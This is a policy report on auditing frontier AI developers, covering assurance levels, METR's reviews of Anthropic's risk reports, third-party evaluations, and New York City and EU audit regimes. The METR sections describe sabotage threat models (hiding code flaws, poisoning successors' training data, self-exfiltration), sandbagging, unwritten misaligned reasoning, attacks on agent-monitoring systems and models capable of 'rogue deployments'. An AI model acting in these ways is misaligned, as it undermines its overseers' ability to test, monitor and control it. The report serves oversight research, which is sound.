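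The auditor should judge the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can give a false picture of the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it:

- In portfolio blindness, the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system. The public chatbot may be well protected while an internal research model has fewer safeguards and more permissions.
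- Configuration drift means that the system has changed since the audit, or that the test version never matched the one in use. The weights can stay the same while the company relaxes a filter or lets the model search the web.
- Safe components can form an unsafe whole. A model may refuse to plan a cyberattack but help with each step when a user spreads the steps over separate conversations. The opposite also happens, when strong controls make a worrying model fairly safe.
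- A boundary mismatch occurs when the company guards its product well and its secrets badly. A thief who copies the weights escapes every safeguard the auditor tested. At least two frontier developers have already lost research secrets to theft.

To avoid these errors, the auditor has to examine the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware, and the company's governance. Hardware records can reveal gaps in the other evidence. For example, if the company's chips were busy for a month and no project on its list accounts for that use, the company may have trained a model it didn't mention.

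### Four levels of assurance

Few auditors will get enough time and access to do all this, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The last column gives their forecast from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, plus its written reasoning; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Run private tests for dangerous abilities; briefly attack the safeguards; interview key staff | Now |
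| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to the main systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; safety cases; staff in several departments | Repeat some of the company's tests; attack the safeguards extensively; confirm that customers get the audited model; compare decisions with policy | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Monitor models and computing use automatically; review major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
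| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; full access for several independent teams; short-notice access to buildings and staff | Verify the hardware; inspect without warning; reward whistleblowers; attack the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, she relies heavily on what the company tells her. She can conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. She can catch sloppy work and selective reporting of test results, but still assumes nobody is actively deceiving her. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for parties with no reason to trust each other, such as the United States and China if they ever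 agreed on AI safety standards.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. A leading developer can easily afford either, but persuading it to open its records is harder.

### METR's first review of a risk report

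METR was once reluctant to call itself an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its work has since come closer to auditing.

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) had determined that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its policy would require such a report, so no decision under the policy depended on the result.

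METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes nine ways in which Anthropic thought sabotage could happen. A model might, for instance, hide flaws in code, corrupt the training data of its successors, or copy itself out of the company. Anthropic considered the overall risk very low but not negligible, and gave three general reasons:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
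2. It can't reliably hide its reasoning while working on complex tasks.
3. It probably has no dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

METR read the full report, samples of test data, the evidence behind the decision on the threshold, and a review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team. It also interviewed key employees and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. In a follow-up question, it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on.

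METR agreed that the risk was low. It accepted the first reason and mostly accepted the other two. Its main objection was that a model might be able to act on a bad motive without writing it out. Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, though METR thought this unlikely.

Anthropic and METR also disagreed about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic argued that pretending to be weak would rarely help a model with bad intentions, because people give weak models fewer opportunities to do damage. METR replied that such a model might hide its strength while it waited for a better opportunity.

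METR raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues with an earlier draft of the report, and Anthropic changed the report in response. METR's published review lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues. METR thought even the significant issues did not affect the main conclusion.

Anthropic redacted small parts of its report, on subjects such as training methods and the filtering of training data. METR compared the full and public versions and found that the redactions struck a reasonable balance between commercial secrecy and transparency. The only two that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Readers therefore have to trust METR that the conclusion also holds for Opus 4.1.

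Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of them work at METR, so their judgement isn't independent. It also seems slightly generous, because METR relied on documents, interviews and its own earlier measurements, and does not appear to have tested the models again for the review.

### The risk reports of 2026

The next reviews were more critical. In May, METR (2026) found that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and question framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately. For this work, METR could read five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions,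 according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

METR then reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report separately, with very different levels of access. The first part concerned misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings and focused on Claude Mythos 5 and a model called only "Model 2". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims on the subject, including that the models probably have no strong abilities that they conceal, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. It also names several limitations, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

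Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept their conclusions.

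An auditor who works only from such a document can judge whether the reasoning is sound, but not whether the monitoring works. METR had tested the monitoring separately, which complements a review of the document. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks earlier in the year attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

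METR had much more information for the other part, on automated research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

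In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so the evidence could not show whether the company was above or below 2, though the public wording suggested that it could. Giving that impression did not require a false statement, and a reader without the private version could not have noticed the problem. Auditors therefore have good reason to compare the public and private versions of a document sentence by sentence.

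### How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR's most ambitious work so far is an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much of the acceleration comes from AI itself. This matters for safety because AI that builds better AI could leave little time to test each new model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

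*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing its access as unprecedented. That access included data on each stage of training, the computing power used, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

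METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa notes that most, but not all, of the staff involved held this view. METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which on the simplest reading means that Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

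The redactions were much larger than in 2025. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

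The hidden evidence might not settle the question. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained very uncertain. But readers who see only the public figures can't tell whether METR weighed the hidden evidence sensibly.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. An auditor checking this personal reading would first have to establish which wording of the threshold applied, since Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated research again, according to the August risk report.

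Brundage and colleagues proposed their scale before the 2026 reviews, so the placements here are this report's own, based on their criteria. The August review of misalignment falls short of AAL-1 because the reviewers had only one document and no access to the models. The assessment of research acceleration lies between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It lasted almost three months and drew on internal data about computing and training, as AAL-2 requires. But it addressed a single question, whereas an AAL-2 audit also examines how the company makes safety decisions and confirms that customers get the model the auditors tested. METR's review of the August section on automated research was part of the same project and belongs at the same level.

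### Reviews at other developers

Other developers have had fewer reviews of this kind. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and none of a risk report by Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Outsiders may have reviewed such documents privately, but the public can't rely on unpublished reviews.

OpenAI comes closest to Anthropic. In 2025, METR reviewed the methods OpenAI used to study the dangers of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish, and later reported how the company had followed up its recommendations. The timing mattered because a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. In October 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

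OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. A competitor has the expertise for this work and little reason to be lenient, except that it may hope for lenient treatment in return.

In early 2026, METR tested internal models at Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in a joint exercise, and could read the models' written reasoning. It examined whether AI agents could cause serious harm inside a company, whether they might try, and whether anyone would stop them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies already had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" in pursuit of their own goals. Each company received a private report and had a say in which of its non-public evidence METR could use in public, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

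Most outside work is narrower than this. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. An assessment like this can support a finding about the model but provides very little evidence about the company.

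Even model testing is mostly done by the developers themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, and finds that developers ran 68% of the evaluations internally. METR also tests some models without the developer's involvement, including several from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. This keeps the developer from influencing the result, but the testers learn nothing about the company's internal models or how it makes decisions.

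### What developers want from outside assessors

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents frontier developers' own view of outside assessments. It covers practices that the Forum's member companies use or have considered, and describes three functions for outside assessors.

The first is confirmation, in which the assessor checks the developer's own work in one or more of three ways:

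- She can replicate a test, ideally one whose result was surprising or close to a threshold.
- She can review the method, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or just skill at solving puzzles. This works best early, while the developer can still change the test, but it won't reveal mistakes in how somebody ran it.
- She can review the whole argument that leads from the test results to the claim that a model is safe. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are mostly of this kind.

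The second function, robustness, means testing the same safety claims with methods the assessor chooses herself, including attacks on the safeguards. This can reveal problems that all the developer's tests would miss. The third is supplementation, where outsiders provide the developer with expertise or extra staff. For example, a biologist might design a test for the company, which is useful but doesn't check anyone else's work.

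A developer's test result is hard to replicate when it falls near a threshold. Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model completes at least 50 of 100 tasks, and the developer reports a score of 47. If the model's true success rate is 47%, an assessor who repeats the test perfectly will still get 50 or more about three times in ten. Before calling the developer's result wrong, the assessor should run the tasks many more times, and agree with the developer beforehand on what to do if the answer remains unclear.

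The report is a useful guide to methods, but it leaves most of the control with the companies. The Forum says that outside assessments complement internal ones but don't replace them, and that developers may decide when to use outsiders and how deeply to involve them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise describes these evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. A developer could follow all this advice and still never let an outsider examine the decision it is least sure about. Under Brundage and colleagues' plan, by contrast, an auditor who found a problem could widen the audit.

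### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, looks for evidence that developers respond to outside findings. Stephen Casper, who also led the paper against relying on black-box access, wrote it with three colleagues. The study covers 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations.

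The researchers identified 1,120 separate findings in these reports. Using the developers' own safety frameworks as the standard, they classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response only counted if the company had publicly documented it and linked it to the finding.

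The study found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). It found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have dealt with some of the 86% of serious problems counted as unaddressed, because a developer may fix a flaw without announcing it, or announce the fix without naming the people who found the flaw. If companies had quietly dealt with half of these 154 problems, they would have responded to 57% of the significant findings, rather than the 14% in the public record. The figures also depend on how the researchers judged what was serious and what was proportionate.

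The study shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone acted on the findings. Even when a company announces a fix, the problem may remain. Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for evaluators to verify the fixes.

METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report shows how an audit can work on a small scale. Anthropic answered METR's questions and revised the report, and METR then published its remaining objections. An evaluator who sends a company a list of flaws and gets no reply can't report which ones the company has resolved.

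### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies to verify the slowdown. Krywko reports that the evaluators at Anthropic would get about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

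A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would therefore see the evidence on the public's behalf and should hold no equity in the company.

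METR had been working at Anthropic since August, before the essay appeared, so its assessment of research acceleration gives an early idea of how the arrangement might work. The review of the August misalignment section does not show this, because METR had agreed to that review under older terms. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future work.

The mathematician and AI auditor Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that Amodei's view of what auditing requires was "extremely naive". In his experience, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because auditors most need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since nobody can audit work they don't understand.

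METR's fifteen interviews partly address the first complaint, but not the second. Two and a half people working 40 hours a week for eleven weeks comes to about 1,100 hours. The audit of AstraZeneca's AI governance took about 2,000 hours and included no technical tests. METR needed less time because it asked a narrower question, but a team of that size could not examine everything a frontier developer does. Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards also both raise the problem that working alongside employees for months may make auditors reluctant to criticise them.

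The harder dispute is about redaction. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right in its first proposal to withhold material has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", and Amodei's promise not to redact a finding for being unfavourable does not fully reassure her.

METR's assessment supports both sides. Anthropic let METR publish an estimate that was in tension with Anthropic's own public statement in August, as Amodei's promise would require. But the promise protects only findings, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence behind them. Its reason fits what Edwards expects, since details that would help a competitor catch up are commercially valuable. Publishing them could also speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow, and an outsider can't tell which of these concerns decided a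 particular redaction.

In 2025, METR publicly judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria: their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between secrecy and transparency, and whether they affected METR's disagreements with the report. The same criteria apply when a company redacts the auditor's own report, but then someone other than the auditor or the company should apply them, and that person would have to read the full text. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions as a necessary tradeoff, but thinks Congress should see the unredacted report and supports a proposal to subpoena the company.

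## What audits do laws and agreements require, and what have they produced?

A company that volunteers for an audit usually has a say in the standard, but when a law requires the audit, the legislature decides what the auditor compares the evidence with. New York City prescribes a calculation for hiring tools. The EU makes large online platforms assess their own risks and has auditors judge the result. Illinois lets frontier developers write their own safety policies and will make them hire auditors every year.

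| Regime | Main criterion | Who checks | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A fixed calculation | Independent auditor, yearly | Few published audits, but good studies of why |
| EU Digital Services Act | Duties in the act, including a risk assessment | Independent auditor, yearly | Two rounds of reports and part of a third |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Requirements in the act | Mostly the provider itself | None yet |
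| EU code for general-purpose AI | The company's framework, within the code's rules | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Too early to judge |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | The company's published framework | State officials; no compulsory audit | No required audits to judge |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company's framework and the act | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | None yet |
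| White House accord | The company's internal controls | External auditor or evaluator | None yet |

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Under the law, an employer may use software that makes or strongly shapes hiring and promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

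The city's rules require the auditor to calculate a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that scores people rather than selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample instead of the selection rate. The summary must contain these figures, the number of applicants, the number whose sex or race is unknown, and the source of the data. The rules cover combinations of sex and race that the pymetrics audit missed, because the company checked race and gender separately.

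Local Law 144 sets no limit on how much a tool's selection rates may differ between groups. An employer whose tool passes Black women at half the rate of white men complies if it publishes that figure, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. The auditor reports a number without concluding whether the tool is fair, so two competent auditors with the same data should get the same result, which is the main attraction of a fixed metric. But the calculation leaves out age and disability and doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees.

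Pooling data can also hide a disparity at one employer. Employers may share an audit that pools their records, as long as each has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose ten employers of equal size use the same tool. Nine pass half of the men and half of the women, while the tenth passes half of the men and a quarter of the women. The pooled impact ratio for women is 0.475 / 0.5 = 0.95, and the tenth employer can publish that figure instead of its own ratio of 0.5.

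Few employers publish audit reports. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The 95% of employers without a report didn't necessarily break the law, because many may not use such tools, and the city's definition leaves a lot of room for argument. It covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion that people reached from other factors. If an employer decides that its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than the interview, it needs no audit and doesn't have to explain that decision to anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken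 the law or isn't covered by it.

Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law left key terms unclear, so auditors, software vendors and employers decided among themselves what it meant in practice. The researchers judged that these interpretations failed to protect applicants.

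The city did little to find offenders. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

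The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation, so a year of daily use could cost an employer nearly $550,000. But employers have so far run very little risk of a fine for publishing nothing, and publishing a bad ratio gives applicants evidence for a lawsuit. New York's experience is weak evidence about whether a fixed metric reduces bias, because most employers never published a ratio. It is much better evidence that a precise criterion achieves little if employers can decide for themselves whether it applies.

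### The EU's audits of online platforms

The scope of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is easier to establish because the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates each online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these services must assess the "systemic risks" they create, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children, and act to reduce them. They also have many narrower duties, such as answering complaints from users. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year.

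Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out how the auditors must work. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it writes the accountants' audit risk model into law. Errors in the test environment that a platform gives its auditor also count as misstatements, just as errors in the data do. A test version set up to behave better than the real one would therefore legally be a misstatement.

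The auditor gives an opinion on each duty that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the auditor must recommend improvements. The platform publishes the audit report within three months of the audit's completion, and regulators can use the results in their supervision, according to the summary on EUR-Lex. The platform must also report how it will carry out the recommendations or explain why it won't.

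KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in how people view the audit system.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a report | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
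| Opinions on individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Most platforms failed overall, even though only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative, because one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. A platform with 30 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would fail at least one 84% of the time. Readers therefore learn very little from the overall opinion and have to read the opinion on each duty.

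The duty platforms failed most often in 2025 was to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative opinion on this duty. They gave no negative opinions on the rules about recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see, although up to a quarter of the opinions on some of those rules had been negative the year before.

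The fall in negative opinions may reflect better conduct by platforms or easier audits. The percentages don't show which, because the second round included four new services, X (formerly Twitter) had replaced its most critical auditor, and auditors had no agreed way of testing.

### Whose definition of the law?

In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) gives reasons to suspect that the audits were easy. He expected the auditors to explain how they read the law. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and someone has to decide what counts as frequent. When the accounting firm EY audited Facebook, it generally copied the text of the law as its criterion and added Facebook management's own definitions of terms where they existed. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation.

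Facebook defines "frequently" as at least seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. It defines answering a complaint "without undue delay" as answering within 72 hours. Both figures could be reasonable, though Holznagel finds the first surprisingly lenient. An auditor who accepts them can establish that Facebook follows its own rules, but not that those rules satisfy the DSA. The reports are still useful because they made these definitions public.

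The same approach weakens the good results on recommender systems. Platforms must offer users at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram don't remember this choice, so users have to keep making it. EY did not raise the problem in its first reports. When EY audited YouTube, it checked that the documentation and code matched the public description of the recommender system, but stated that it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements about other platforms.

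The regulation partly allows this, because it requires auditors to test algorithms only if they still have "reasonable doubts" after their other checks. Holznagel argues that years of research, press reports and whistleblowers' accounts should give any auditor such doubts. Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined the audit reports on three rules about algorithms and write that little is known about how well current practice ensures compliance.

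Risk assessments have even fewer agreed benchmarks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors mostly checked procedures. They asked whether the platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. A platform must assess a new feature's risks before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact. At least three auditors, for example, recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but none of them said that a particular feature should have been assessed.

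KPMG's figures for 2025 suggest that auditors remained cautious. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, auditors gave 30% of services a positive opinion, 43% a positive opinion with comments and 9% a negative opinion. They reached no conclusion on the other 17%.

Auditors can argue in their defence that if the law doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, an accountant who chooses a limit is making policy. Holznagel accepts that interpreting the law would make audits more subjective, but considers this a strength because auditors, platforms, regulators and campaigners could then debate specific interpretations. His position fits the wording of Article 37, which requires an assessment of compliance. It would work better if the Commission published more guidance, because without it each platform has a reason to look for the auditor with the most lenient interpretation.

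### Silence during investigations

Auditors also left out many of the most important duties. An association of large accounting firms advises its members that they should often give no opinion on a duty when the Commission is already investigating the platform's compliance with it. Auditors argue that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen, and Albert suspects they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. In the first round, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok.

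Holznagel finds no basis for this in the DSA. The law lets platforms remove confidential information from the public version of a report, but that doesn't excuse an auditor from doing the work. EY also stated that Facebook had cooperated fully, so EY could not blame a lack of access.

By contrast, X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions despite an open investigation. It was the only auditor in that round to find that a platform had failed in its duties on systemic risk. FTI criticised gaps in X's assessment of its recommender system, content moderation and advertising. For example, X left some borderline posts online but showed them to fewer people. X counted this policy only as a safeguard, but leaving the posts up may also create a risk, and FTI expected X to examine both effects.

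X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired another auditor, BDO, which followed the accounting firms' advice and gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. KPMG reports that X received no negative opinion on any individual duty in the second round. BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, while EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion for the same reason. Comparing only the overall results would therefore wrongly suggest that the auditors had found more faults at X.

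In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, but it had not yet decided whether X had broken its duties on systemic risk. KPMG counts 58 formal requests for information and 15 investigations since the DSA took effect. By January 2026, the Commission had closed three of the investigations, two with binding promises and one with the fine against X.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including those that use AI to impersonate public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to the Commission, the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. Meta can still reply, and the finding may change. The Commission opened this investigation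 in April 2024, and EY gave no opinion on Facebook's and Instagram's risk assessments in its first audit reports. With an opinion in those reports, EY could have warned the public about the weakness two years earlier.

### The third round

According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), platforms began publishing their third round of reports in late 2026, and some had not done so by 1 December. Most companies now compare their measures for children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, but they give auditors a more specific standard than the act's requirement of "appropriate and proportionate" measures. Under the guidelines, for instance, asking users their age is not enough.

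Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that verification would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI Consulting, which audits Pornhub too, rejected this argument and found the company non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. So an auditor can disagree with a client on substance, at least when the Commission has explained what it expects. The repeated finding also shows that a negative opinion doesn't force a company to change.

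The audits are expanding to cover more rules and more services. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Compact expects the third round to cover a code of conduct on disinformation, for the companies that signed it, and new rules on giving researchers data. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, there are now 28 designated services, and the three new ones must comply by January 2027. Search Engine Journal reports that about 159 million people in the EU use ChatGPT search each month.

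ChatGPT's first DSA audit will therefore cover a product built on a frontier model. The auditor will have to judge how OpenAI assesses the service's risks to people in the EU, which is a narrower task than auditing OpenAI's research or unreleased models. The service consists mostly of an algorithm, so if the auditor also declines to give an opinion on the design of the algorithms, she will have little left to examine.

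### The EU AI Act

The AI Act relies less on outside auditors than the DSA. It lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, education, credit scoring and parts of policing. For most of them, the provider checks its own system against the act's requirements and declares that it conforms. The imaginary hiring tool may need an independent audit in New York, but its maker could sell it in Paris after a self-assessment.

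Outside assessment matters mainly in two areas:

- For biometric systems, the provider needs an independent body, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied technical standards that the EU recognises for this purpose. If it has, it may assess itself.
- AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the existing assessment for that product. This often involves a notified body.

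A notified body's assessment is closer to certification than to the DSA's yearly audits. The notified body decides whether the system, or the provider's quality management, meets the requirements before the system is sold. If the provider changes the system substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

Neither route has produced results yet, because the rules have been delayed. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026. The rules for the listed uses are to apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

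The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers whose models pose systemic risks can follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply. The code requires them to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions:

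- The developer can show that the model is at least as safe, with regard to that risk, as a model that has already gone through the process.
- It has looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions have a sensible purpose, since developers release many similar models and few people can test whether a model can help with biological weapons. But the developer is the first to judge whether a model is similar enough and whether an evaluator is qualified, so the Commission will need to check how often developers rely on the exceptions.

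The evaluators test the model, but the code doesn't require them to audit whether the company follows its safety framework. If they find that a model gives more help with hacking than the developer had measured, that is evidence of the risk. Somebody else has to ask whether the developer then applied the safeguards it promised in its framework. The Commission can ask, and the AI Act lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

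### State laws built on company policy

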